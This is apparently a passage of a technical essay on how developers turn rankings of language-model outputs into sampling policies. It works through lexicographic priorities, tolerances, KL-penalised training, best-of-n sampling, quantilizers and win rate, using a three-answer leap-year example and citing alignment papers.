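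In practice, T applies to one token at a time, and setting it to zero gives greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Suppose outputs A, B and C have trained probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, and A starts with "366" while B and C both start with "The". Greedy decoding picks "The" first because its probability is 0.60. C is then more likely than B, so the system always outputs C, which is wrong, even though A is the best output and the most likely one as a whole.

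Intermediate settings can mislead in the same way. At T = 0.5 the token-by-token rule lowers A's probability from 0.40 to 0.31, while applying the same T to whole outputs would raise it to 0.46. "The" is likely only because two outputs share it, and the token-by-token rule doesn't correct for this because it rescales the probabilities after "The" separately.

Zhang finds a similar mismatch in training. One can adjust each next-token distribution exponentially according to how much each token raises the expected reward under the policy that generated the data. The product of these adjusted probabilities over a response generally differs from the response's probability under the exponential policy over whole responses, because the constants that make each next-token distribution sum to 1 depend on the earlier tokens.

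## Lexicographic priorities

Some developers would not accept any extra chance of a wrong answer, however small, in return for clearer right ones. They prefer B (right but less clear) for certain to any gamble between A (right and clear) and C (wrong), even one with a 99.9999% chance of A. Yet they prefer A to B when A is certain, so no lottery between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. This violates the continuity axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can't give them a utility scale.

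### Lists of utilities

According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered such preferences in 1947, and Hausner developed the theory in 1954. His theorem, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state it in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, assumes completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. A ranking of lotteries satisfies these three axioms exactly when we can assign each outcome a list of utilities so that the ranking orders lotteries by expected first utility, breaks ties by expected second utility, and so on down the list. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the case where each list has one entry.

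For a developer who puts correctness first, the lists could be (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 0) for C. The first entry records whether the answer is right, and the second whether it is also clear. The policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) then has an expected list of (0.9, 0.6). It loses to always producing B, which has (1, 0), because 1 is more than 0.9 and the comparison stops there. (The lists for vanishing probabilities had several probability distributions and one utility scale. Hausner's have one distribution and several scales.)

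The developer can still change the zero and the unit of each entry, and can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. This last change doesn't affect the ranking of lotteries, because the second entry matters only among lotteries that tie on the first, and the change adds the same amount to each of those. The clarity of the wrong answer relative to the right ones therefore makes no difference. If C's list were (0, 5), the second entry of every policy would rise by 5 · p(C), which is the same for all policies that tie on correctness.

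Within a priority level, the developer still needs cardinal utilities. Suppose the system could also produce a fourth output, correct and fairly clear, that ranks between A and B. Always producing this output guarantees a correct answer, and so does tossing a coin between A and B. To choose between these options, the developer has to know whether the new output's utility is above or below the midpoint between A's and B's.

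Giving correctness priority over clarity leaves the developer with one fewer number to specify, because no exchange rate between the two is needed. For n outputs, some right and some wrong, the developer needs n clarity scores. Three of these numbers can be fixed arbitrarily, since changing the zero or the unit of the clarity scale, or adding a multiple of the first entry to the scores, leaves every choice the same. That leaves n − 3 numbers, besides the order of the outputs and the division into right and wrong. Without a priority, the developer needs n − 2. With three outputs, the priority leaves no numbers to specify, but with a thousand the developer still needs 997 instead of 998.

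If the first entry takes only two values, such as "right" and "wrong", the numbers assigned to them don't matter either, because the expected first entry always rises with the probability of a right answer. Comparing that probability is enough. Shakerinava and colleagues reach this case through an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. They prove that such a chooser compares lotteries first by their probability of safety and then, if those are equal, by the expected utility of the safe outcomes. With three grades of error, the numbers in the first entry would matter again, because someone would have to decide, for example, whether a 1% chance of answering 500 is worse than a 2% chance of answering 365.

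### Opposite priorities with the same ranking

The ranking A, B, C also fits the opposite priority. A developer with room for only one line might care first about producing A and only then about avoiding C. The lists are then (1, 1) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. Among the six policies compared earlier, this developer ranks (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) first and the policy that always produces B last. The developer who puts correctness first ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) first and the policy that always produces B second.

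Both would always produce A if they could. A KL budget prevents this, and then the two orders lead to different policies.

| KL budget | First make C as unlikely as possible | First make A as likely as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.465, 0.465, 0.070) | (0.643, 0.178, 0.178) |
| ln 1.5 (0.405) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.773, 0.114, 0.114) |
| 0.5 | (0.714, 0.286, 0) | (0.819, 0.091, 0.091) |
| ln 3 (1.099) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

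The smallest change that makes C less likely is to scale up A and B equally, and the smallest change that makes A more likely is to scale down B and C equally.

The two policies for a budget of ln 1.5 are also the limits of ordinary expected-utility maximisation as u(B) approaches u(A) or u(C). If A has a utility of 1, B has b and C has 0, expected utility weights the chance of a right answer by b and the chance of A by 1 − b. The ratio of the weight on correctness to the weight on clarity is therefore b to 1 − b, which is 2 to 1 on scale H and 1 to 2 on scale L. As b approaches 1, this ratio grows without limit and the policy approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0). As b approaches 0, the ratio shrinks to zero and the policy approaches (0.773, 0.114, 0.114).

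The ranking doesn't determine which limit applies, or whether either does, but the rule "no gain in clarity justifies any more errors" does. A developer with three outputs who adopts this rule can choose among all lotteries over them without measuring anything. But the rule is about lotteries, and an annotator who only ranks A, B and C never expresses it.

### Any reduction in the first risk wins

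Suppose one policy is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and another is (0, 0.9901, 0.0099). The second is wrong one time fewer in 10,000 but never gives a clear answer. A developer who strictly puts correctness first must choose the second. On an interval scale, that choice would make sense only if B lay about 99.99% of the way from C to A.

Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives an everyday example. Driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache has perhaps a one in ten million chance of killing somebody. If lives have strict priority over headaches, the drive is forbidden, however many headaches it would cure.

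For a policy that samples, another drawback of strict priorities is that the lower criteria rarely have any effect. Language models normally give every possible response some probability, so two trained policies will hardly ever have exactly the same chance of being wrong. In the table of budgets, the policy that puts correctness first produces A and B equally often at a budget of 0.2, although A is better. Clarity affects the policy only when the budget exceeds ln 1.5, because only then can several policies avoid C entirely. If clarity comes first instead, the system gives wrong answers as often as clumsy ones at every budget below ln 3.

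An exact filter would restore the ties. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that AI systems first discard every action that violates an active constraint, such as privacy or legality, and then maximise softer preferences among the rest. In the leap-year example, an exact filter turns the reference model into (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the developer then trains with a KL penalty at β = 1, the system produces A 73% of the time on scale H and 88% on scale L, so the gap between A and B still matters after the filter removes C. If the filter sometimes misses a wrong answer, policies again differ in their chance of error, and a strict priority again decides between them by that chance alone.

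### A tolerance brings a number back

The usual reply is to ignore small differences in the first criterion. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that strict priorities face problems however they treat risk, even with a threshold. If any chance of breaking an absolute rule makes an action wrong, then almost every action is wrong, since it might break some forgotten promise. If only certainty counts, the rule almost never applies. A threshold between 0 and 1 avoids both results, but it leads to a paradox when actions are combined. With a limit of 1%, a developer is allowed to give either of two answers that each have a 0.8% chance of being wrong, but not both, because the chance that at least one is wrong is about 1.6%.

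The developer therefore has to decide whether the limit applies to one answer, one conversation or a year of service. Similarly, Huemer argues that a court that convicts on anything less than certainty will almost surely punish some innocent people over time, even if each verdict stays within the limit.

A threshold also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million indistinguishable pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and a rule that ignores outcomes with a chance below one in five million. The rule ignores the chance of taking the poisoned pill. But if each pill counts as a separate outcome, all 10 million fall below the threshold, and the rule ignores everything that could happen. Long responses from a language model raise the same problem, because each exact wording may be extremely unlikely. A threshold on error therefore makes sense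 only for the total probability of all wrong responses. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable, which replaces the numerical threshold with a judgment about what is normal.

Treating near-ties as ties can also produce cycles. Suppose a developer ignores differences of up to 0.05 in the chance of a right answer, and compares three policies:

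| Policy | Chance of a right answer | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.46, 0.04) | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.12, 0.08) | 0.92 | 0.8 |

The developer prefers each policy to the one above it, because the difference in correctness is within the tolerance and A is more likely. But the developer also prefers the first policy to the last, because their difference in correctness, 0.08, exceeds the tolerance. These preferences violate transitivity and leave the developer open to the money pump.

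Comparing every policy with the safest one available prevents the cycle. However, the choice between two policies can then depend on whether another is available, even one the developer would not choose. When all three policies are available, the developer keeps the first two and picks (0.5, 0.46, 0.04). If the first is unavailable, the other two are within tolerance of each other, and the developer switches to (0.8, 0.12, 0.08).

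A fixed limit removes this dependence but conflicts with independence. If the developer allows at most 5% errors and wants as much of A as possible within that limit, they prefer B for certain to (0.9, 0, 0.1), which exceeds the limit. Mixing each option equally with A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.95, 0, 0.05). Both mixtures are within the limit, and the second has far more of A, so the preference reverses.

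If the system can choose only B, the gamble (0.9, 0, 0.1) or a mixture of the two, the same limit makes a 50–50 mixture strictly better than always producing B. By contrast, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priorities some deterministic policy is always optimal in the finite sequential problems they study. Strict priorities violate only continuity, so the earlier argument against randomising still holds.

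### Tolerances in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions step by step and learns from the rewards. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) trained systems with several rewards ranked by priority. In one family of their algorithms, the system estimates how much of each reward an action will eventually bring. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, then filters those by the second reward in the same way, and so on.

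Their proof that the system learns a truly lexicographic policy requires τ to be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, which a trainer usually can't know beforehand. For any τ, they prove that the eventual loss in the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 at each step could therefore reduce the first reward by up to 1 in total.

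Skalse and colleagues suggest that a trainer who doesn't know the scale of the reward could set the tolerance as a proportion of the highest estimated value. The rule would then depend on where the scale puts zero, whereas with a fixed tolerance it depends on the unit. For example, a 5% tolerance separates the best two actions if they are worth 10 and 9, but treats them as equal if 100 is added to both.

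The agents in the experiments had to minimise a safety cost first and then maximise reward. In a grid world with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent a tenth of the time, one of the lexicographic algorithms was the safest tested but obtained no reward. Two others were about as safe as most methods designed for fixed constraints, and obtained more reward. In a simulated traffic intersection, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, though the lexicographic ones still improved on the second objective.

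### Priorities for language models

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) train language models to prioritise trustworthiness over helpfulness. They consider strict lexicographic optimisation infeasible for large neural networks, so their goal sets a threshold that the first objective must meet. The model scores its own responses for harmlessness (or honesty) and helpfulness. One response is preferred to another if it scores higher on harmlessness, or if the two tie on harmlessness and it scores higher on helpfulness. In either case, the two score differences must add up to at least a margin δ.

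In the leap-year example, both priorities would produce the same pairs, so this kind of data can't show how to trade chances of A against chances of C. The training also gives more weight to pairs whose total scores (harmlessness plus helpfulness) are further apart. If one response is a point more harmless and a point less helpful than the other, their totals are equal and the pair gets no weight, even though a priority should settle this kind of conflict.

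The results fit a trade-off better than a strict priority. On one set of safety prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the original Llama model scored 8.22 for harmlessness and 6.09 for helpfulness. Huang and colleagues' method raised these scores to 8.85 and 6.22. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised harmlessness to 9.79 but lowered helpfulness to 3.20. A strict priority on harmlessness would select the fine-tuned model. Most people would probably prefer the model produced by Huang and colleagues' method, but justifying that choice requires either a harmlessness threshold no higher than 8.85, above which helpfulness decides, or an exchange rate between harmlessness and helpfulness.

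*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) argues that weighted sums can't enforce a lexicographic priority for safety, and describes its method as removing harmful continuations before improving the rest. But the method works by subtracting λ times a learned "harm vector" from the model's parameters, then multiplying each token's probability by a reward model's probability for that token raised to the power 1/β. Neither step normally sets a probability to zero, so λ and β determine how rare harmful text becomes.

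Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) are more open about the trade-off in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. Their method filters out tokens that fail a safety criterion during generation. A single threshold limits the probability of intervening when the unfiltered response would have been safe. Users set this threshold according to how many needless interventions they will accept for more safety.

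### When large weights are enough

Instead of a list, a developer could use one utility in which correctness has a large weight M:

u = M · (1 if the answer is right) + (1 if it is also clear)

This gives A a utility of M + 1, B a utility of M and C a utility of 0. For single outputs, any positive M produces the order A, B, C. M reproduces a priority among lotteries only if M times every difference in the chance of a right answer exceeds the opposing difference in the chance of A. Among the six policies, the comparison that needs the largest M is between the policy that always produces B and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). They differ by 0.1 in the chance of a right answer and by 0.6 in the chance of A, so any M above 6 reproduces the whole priority order of the six.

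With finitely many lotteries, a large enough finite weight on the first criterion reproduces the lexicographic ranking, because there is a smallest nonzero difference on that criterion. A finite weight can also identify the best choice from all mixtures of finitely many lotteries. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise note that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

No weight is large enough to reproduce the lexicographic order over the full set of lotteries. A developer with M = 1,000 still prefers (1 − ε, 0, ε) to B for certain whenever ε is below 1 in 1,001. Formulas that aren't averages fail too. For each chance of a right answer between 0 and 1, the lotteries with that chance range from those that never produce A to those that produce it whenever they are right. If a formula could represent the whole order by giving each lottery a number, each chance would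 need its own interval of numbers, and these intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are infinitely more chances between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

A KL budget of ln 1.5 also prevents any finite weight from exactly reproducing the lexicographic choice, because the set of permitted policies has a curved edge. With M = 99, the best policy is about (0.5214, 0.4785, 0.0001), which is close to (0.5, 0.5, 0) but still wrong once in 10,000 answers. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the approximation improves much faster as M grows, and M = 10 already reduces wrong answers to about one in 82,000. A large weight then removes almost all wrong answers and still preserves the preference for clarity, since A stays e times as likely as B.

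Weights that put single outputs in the right order can still be too small for training. *OrderGrad* (2026) reports a baseline that gives a language model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts up to 0.2 for length. Every correct answer scores at least 0.8 and every wrong one at most 0, so the reward ranks any correct answer above any wrong one. But if a full-length attempt is right 60% of the time and a very short guess is right 45% of the time, their expected rewards are about 0.40 and 0.45, so the guess has the higher expected reward despite being wrong more often. In the experiment, the length penalty led to poor performance and collapsed outputs. The reported results don't establish that this trade-off was the cause, but the reward does favour shorter answers whenever they lose less in accuracy than they save in length penalty.

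## Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling draws several outputs from the reference model and keeps the highest-ranked one. A quantilizer samples only from the highest-ranked part of the reference distribution. Both methods produce outputs at random, and both give the same probabilities on scale H as on scale L, so they look like counterexamples to the claim that choosing probabilities requires cardinal utility.

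### Keeping the best of several draws

In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n outputs independently from the reference model and returns the one that ranks highest. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that this leaves the model's parameters unchanged but takes about n times as much computation per answer.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities for finitely many outputs without ties:

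p(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the reference model's chance of producing y or something worse, and F⁻(y) is its chance of producing something worse than y. The probability that all n draws are y or worse is F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting F⁻(y)ⁿ removes the cases where all n are worse than y.

With two draws in the leap-year example, the system returns C only if both draws are C, which has probability 1/9. The probability that both draws are B or C is 4/9, so the system returns B with probability 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 and A with probability 5/9. With three draws, the policy is (19/27, 7/27, 1/27), or about (0.704, 0.259, 0.037). The system uses the scores only to compare draws, so no increasing transformation of the scores can change these probabilities.

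The ranking is enough here because best-of-2 dominates every other rule that makes two draws and returns one of them. Such a rule can return A only if at least one draw is A, which has a chance of 5/9, and a right answer only if at least one draw is right, which has a chance of 8/9. Best-of-2 reaches both limits, so it has the highest expected utility on every scale with this ranking.

### Sampling from the top of the distribution

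Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 for systems whose scores leave out something important. *New paper*, a summary by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximiser, if the reference distribution reflects what people would do.

A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. With q = 1/2, the top half consists of all of A's probability, 1/3, and half of B's, 1/6. Dividing both by 1/2 gives the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) on either scale. With q = 1 the quantilizer is the reference model, and with q = 1/3 or less it always produces A.

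A q-quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model. So if the scores omit some harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it is under the reference model. For a 0.1-quantilizer, that limit is ten times. Conversely, a policy that satisfies this bound for every such harm must satisfy it for a harm that only one output causes, so it can't make that output more than 1/q times as likely.

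Among all policies that respect this cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility on every scale with the same ranking of outputs. To prove it, take the k best outputs, for any k. Under the cap, their combined probability is at most 1/q times their combined reference probability, and it can't exceed 1. The quantilizer reaches the lower of these limits for every k, because it gives outputs their full allowance, from best to worst, until the total is 1. It therefore dominates every other policy under the cap.

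Best-of-n also respects a cap, since it never multiplies an output's probability by more than n. A quantilizer with q = 1/n therefore dominates best-of-n. In the example, the quantilizer with q = 1/2 is always right and produces A two thirds of the time, while best-of-2 is right eight times in nine and produces A five times in nine.

### Limits that need the scale and limits that don't

Total variation distance also measures how far a policy departs from the reference model. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which is the amount of probability moved from some outputs to others. If this distance is limited to 0.2, the best policy moves a probability of 0.2 from C to A.

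In general, the trainer takes probability from the worst output first, then from the next worst, and gives it all to the best. With a limit of δ, the combined probability of the k best outputs can rise by at most δ and cannot exceed 1. This policy achieves the largest permitted rise for every k, so it is dominant.

| Limit on the policy | Best on H | Best on L |
|---|---|---|
| No output more than twice as likely as under the reference | (0.667, 0.333, 0) | (0.667, 0.333, 0) |
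| Total variation at most 0.2 | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) |
| KL divergence at most ln 1.5 | (0.717, 0.252, 0.031) | (0.764, 0.162, 0.074) |

No policy under the KL limit dominates the others, because making A as likely as possible conflicts with removing C. The cap and the total variation limit don't create this conflict.

The two ordinal limits give very different protection against omitted costs. A total variation limit of 0.2 lets the trainer add 0.2 to the probability of an output that the reference model produces once in a million attempts, or never. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a policy has no guaranteed minimum performance if it gives any probability to an action outside the reference distribution, because the omitted cost of that action could be arbitrarily large.

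Replacing the cap with a penalty can make the best policy depend on the scale of the scores again. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, penalise the total probability that a policy gives to outputs in excess of M times their reference probabilities. They prove that if scores run from 0 to some maximum and the penalty's weight equals that maximum, the best policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 2 and a weight of 3, this policy is (2/3, 1/3, 0) on both H and L, because the penalty for exceeding the cap is at least as large as any gain in expected score.

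With a smaller weight, the solution can depend on the scale. Moving probability from B to A beyond the cap gains 1 per unit on scale H and 2 on scale L. At a weight of 1.5, the trainer should therefore stay at (2/3, 1/3, 0) on H but have the system always produce A on L.

### Choosing n or q

The ranking determines the best policy for a fixed n or q, but not which n or q is best. Best-of-(n+1) dominates best-of-n, and a quantilizer with a lower q dominates one with a higher q, at least until both always produce the top output. A developer who looked only at the ranking would therefore keep raising n or lowering q. The reasons to stop are the compute needed for extra draws and the risk that the scores are wrong. Weighing these against better outputs requires cardinal information.

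Carey's version of Taylor's guarantee makes the trade-off explicit. If the omitted cost is never negative and averages at most k under the reference model, a quantilizer's expected true utility is at least

EU − k/q

where EU is its expected utility on the known scale. Take k = 0.5. On scale H, q = 2/3 guarantees 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75, and q = 1/3 guarantees only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. On scale L, the guarantees are 1.25 and 1.5. These are the best two candidates in the example, so a developer with H should use the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), while a developer with L should always produce A.

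The guarantee also depends on what the scores omit. Carey shows that if the omitted part of utility can be arbitrarily good but not arbitrarily bad, either copying the reference distribution or maximising the known score has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. In his experiments on three simulated games with misleading scores, quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise the score. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, the strictest quantilizer did clearly better in a game with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games.

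A developer who wants to limit harm over several answers can quantilize each answer separately or all of them together. If a system quantilizes each of two answers with q = 1/8, a particular pair can become 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely, and some harms may come only from the combination. Quantilizing whole pairs with a single cap on the increase in probability avoids this multiplication, but then somebody has to rank the pairs.

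Suppose two separate users ask the leap-year question, the reference model answers each independently, and the value of a pair is the sum of its utilities. With q = 4/9, the quantilizer keeps the best four of the nine equally likely pairs. On scale H these are AA, AB, BA and BB, so neither user ever gets a wrong answer. On scale L, AC and CA are better than BB and tie for fourth place, so one of the two users gets a wrong answer a quarter of the time. The ranking of single outputs therefore doesn't determine the policy over pairs, although it is all a quantilizer needs when it handles each answer separately.

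### The scale inside best-of-n

Sessa and colleagues invert the exponential formula to find the utilities for which best-of-n is the best policy under a KL penalty. When single outputs are very unlikely, so that the same output almost never turns up twice among the n draws, the result is

u(y) = ln F(y), with β = 1/(n − 1)

F(y) is the output's percentile under the reference model, written as a fraction. So best-of-n is the policy that KL-penalised training would produce if utility were the logarithm of that percentile. A larger n corresponds to a lower temperature.

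Because of the logarithm, moving up one percentile adds much more utility near the bottom than near the top. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues observe that best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad outputs than to seek excellent ones. They conjecture that this feature and the invariance to increasing transformations make the rule harder to exploit through errors in the scores.

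With few outputs, repeated draws are common, and the formula needs a correction. For best-of-2 in the leap-year example, the ratios of the new probabilities to the old are 5/3 for A, 1 for B and 1/3 for C. On a scale set by the logarithms of these ratios, B is 68% of the way from C to A, close to its place on scale H. With best-of-3, B is at 66%, and the probabilities are within 0.002 of those that a KL penalty with β = 1 gives on scale H (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). A developer who has scale L in mind and uses best-of-3 therefore gets a policy suited to scale H.

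The mismatch lowers expected utility. On scale L, best-of-2 has an expected utility of 2. A trainer who knew the scale could reach 2.05 with the same KL divergence, using the policy (0.603, 0.243, 0.154). On scale H the loss is less than 0.001, because the utility spacing implied by best-of-2 happens to nearly match that of H.

This spacing comes from the reference model. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of 1/3 each. Best-of-2 then gives (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), and B's implied utility is 44% of the way from C's to A's. If the reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it is 79% of the way. The developer's opinion of clumsy answers is the same in all these cases, and only the reference probabilities differ.

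*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with a larger mismatch. The reference model produces three outputs with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays well below the best reward attainable at the same KL divergence until n reaches about 50. This is probably because the utilities it implies differ from the true rewards. For example, the middle output is 18% of the way from worst to best in true reward, but 86% of the way in the utilities implied by best-of-2.

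The mismatch can fade for very long outputs. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) studies a simplified model whose optimum under a KL limit draws each token independently. Best-of-n approaches this optimum for the untransformed reward if n grows exponentially with output length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) relates the two methods in the same limit when tokens can depend on earlier ones. The mismatch probably fades because both methods concentrate on outputs with almost the same average reward per token. Over such a narrow range, a smooth transformation of the reward is nearly linear, so it does little more than change the unit, which the temperature can offset. This reasoning doesn't apply to short factual answers, which have too few tokens for the reward to average out.

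### Win rate as a utility

Developers often compare policies by win rate, the probability that a policy's output beats one drawn from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. Against the uniform reference model, A wins with probability 5/6, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. A policy's win rate is the average of these numbers weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it has the form of an expected utility. The utility of an output is its percentile under the reference model, counting half of the probability that the reference model gives that output.

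Ranking lotteries by win rate therefore satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and it commits the developer to a specific utility for B relative to A and C. With the uniform reference model, that utility is halfway between those of C and A. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) all have a win rate of 2/3, but a developer with H strictly prefers the first and a developer with L strictly prefers the last.

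| Reference model (A, B, C) | Place of B in win rate | Place of B in best-of-2 | Place of B in best-of-n, as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 50% | 68% | 63% |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 69% | 79% | 79% |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 18% | 44% | 30% |

Each percentage shows how far B lies along the scale from C to A. With the second reference model, always producing B has a higher win rate (75%) than a coin toss between A and C (62.5%), but with the third, the coin toss has the higher rate (32.5%, against 15% for B). Comparing against another model instead, such as a strong commercial system, changes B's position again.

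Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, defend win rate on the grounds that preference judgments reveal rewards only up to an increasing transformation. Such a transformation changes expected reward but not win rate. Sriraman and Block add that if the only evidence is pairwise comparisons, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order.

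They are right that comparisons between single outputs don't contain the spacing. But win rate still needs a spacing, and it takes one from the reference model's frequencies. That is a reasonable default for a developer with no view on how B compares with a gamble between A and C, but if a developer does have a view, as someone with H or L does, win rate doesn't use that information.

### Best-of-n with continuous scores

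Gui and colleagues calculate how well best-of-n does when every output is so unlikely that ties practically never happen. A random output's percentile, written as x, is then uniform between 0 and 1. The percentile of the best of n draws has density n · xⁿ⁻¹, and its average is the win rate:

win rate = n/(n + 1)

The density is also the ratio of the new distribution to the old, so the KL divergence is the average of ln(n · xⁿ⁻¹). The average of ln x under best-of-n is −1/n, which gives

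KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 2, the win rate is 66.7% and the divergence 0.19. For n = 16, they are 94.1% and 1.84.

To find the highest win rate at a given divergence, Gui and colleagues treat the percentile as the reward in the usual KL problem. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e raised to a multiple of the percentile. Best-of-n multiplies it by a power of the percentile instead, but the difference in win rate is small. The difference is largest at n = 2, where the best possible win rate at the same divergence is about 67.6%, 0.9 percentage points higher than that of best-of-2.

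The quantilizer, which is optimal under a cap, does worse on this measure. With q = 1/2, it wins 75% of the time at a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, while best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a divergence of 0.64. But best-of-4 makes some outputs nearly four times as likely, and the quantilizer at most doubles any output's probability. Even when both use the same ranking, which one is better depends on the limit the developer cares about.

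Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the divergence formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs and the rewards are distinct and continuously distributed. Beirami and colleagues show that with finitely many outputs, the formulas for divergence and win rate are only upper bounds. For best-of-2 in the leap-year example, the formulas give a divergence of 0.193 and a win rate of 66.7%, but the true values are 0.162 and 64.8%.

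The gap can be much larger. At n = 100 the formula gives a divergence of 3.6, but with three equally likely outputs the divergence cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.1. The approximation is good when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. This condition plausibly holds for essays and stories, but not for a question that most models answer with the same few words.

Developers can also train a policy to imitate best-of-n, so that it needs only one draw per answer. Sessa and colleagues do this in stages, since applying best-of-2 to the output of best-of-2 gives best-of-4. Gui and colleagues train on the best and the worst of n draws. On a dialogue task with n = 8, their model beat the original more often than models trained in other ways did, and the length of its answers changed less. Both methods learn only from the order of the draws.

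### Near-optimal for win rate but not for expected reward

Theorists have mixed views of best-of-n because learned scores contain errors, and a large n makes the system more likely to find an output that the scores overrate. Audrey Huang, Adam Block and others found in 2025 that best-of-n is suboptimal for expected reward, and that a more complicated rule with a chi-squared penalty is optimal.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable result by changing the objective to win rate. They bound how far best-of-n's win rate can fall below that of an arbitrary target policy. They measure the error of the learned scores by how often the scores misorder two outputs drawn from the reference model, and applying an increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change this frequency.

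The bound has two parts. The first grows with n, because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the learned scores misorder one in 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference model, then with n = 16 they may misorder up to 16 in 1,000 pairs that contain a best-of-n output. The second part measures how much of the target policy n draws cannot reproduce, so it shrinks as n grows. With a well-chosen n, the guarantee for best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case guarantee for any method that only draws outputs from the reference model and scores them.

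The lower bound assumes that no single output has positive probability under the reference model, as with continuous scores. The main results measure win rate against the reference model, but Sriraman and Block extend the performance guarantees to other comparison models, provided that no output is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the comparison model as under the reference model.

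The two objectives value rare outputs differently. Suppose the reference model produces a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, and the learned scores rate it too low. This hardly changes the number of misordered pairs, but the loss in expected reward can be very large if the answer is valuable enough. Moving from the 99th percentile to the very top adds at most 0.01 to the win rate, however brilliant the answer. Sriraman and Block prove that low ordering error can't guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

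When rewards have only two values, such as right and wrong, the two objectives agree up to a constant factor, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is near-optimal for both. With more than two values, the result supports best-of-n for developers who accept percentiles as their utility, but not for those who value the rare outputs far more or far less than the percentiles indicate.

### Soft best-of-n

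*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* adds a temperature, λ, to the choice among the n draws. The system picks one draw at random, each with probability proportional to exp(u/λ), where u is the draw's score, instead of always keeping the best. At any positive temperature, this choice depends on the size of the differences between scores, not just their order.

| λ, with n = 2 | Policy on scale H | Policy on scale L |
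|---|---|---|
| Very high | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| 1 | (0.485, 0.367, 0.148) | (0.519, 0.300, 0.181) |
| 0.1 | (0.556, 0.333, 0.111) | (0.556, 0.333, 0.111) |
| Limit at 0 | (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) | (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) |

As λ falls to zero with n fixed, the system almost always picks the better of two different draws, whatever the gap between them. The limit is best-of-n, which needs only the ranking, like the zero-temperature limit of the exponential policy. But best-of-n remains random, because the system can't return A if neither draw is A.

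If n grows without limit while λ stays fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the exponential policy with λ in place of β, and the scale matters again. If λ then goes to zero, the policy always produces A in the limit. Whether any randomness is left therefore depends on the order of the two limits.

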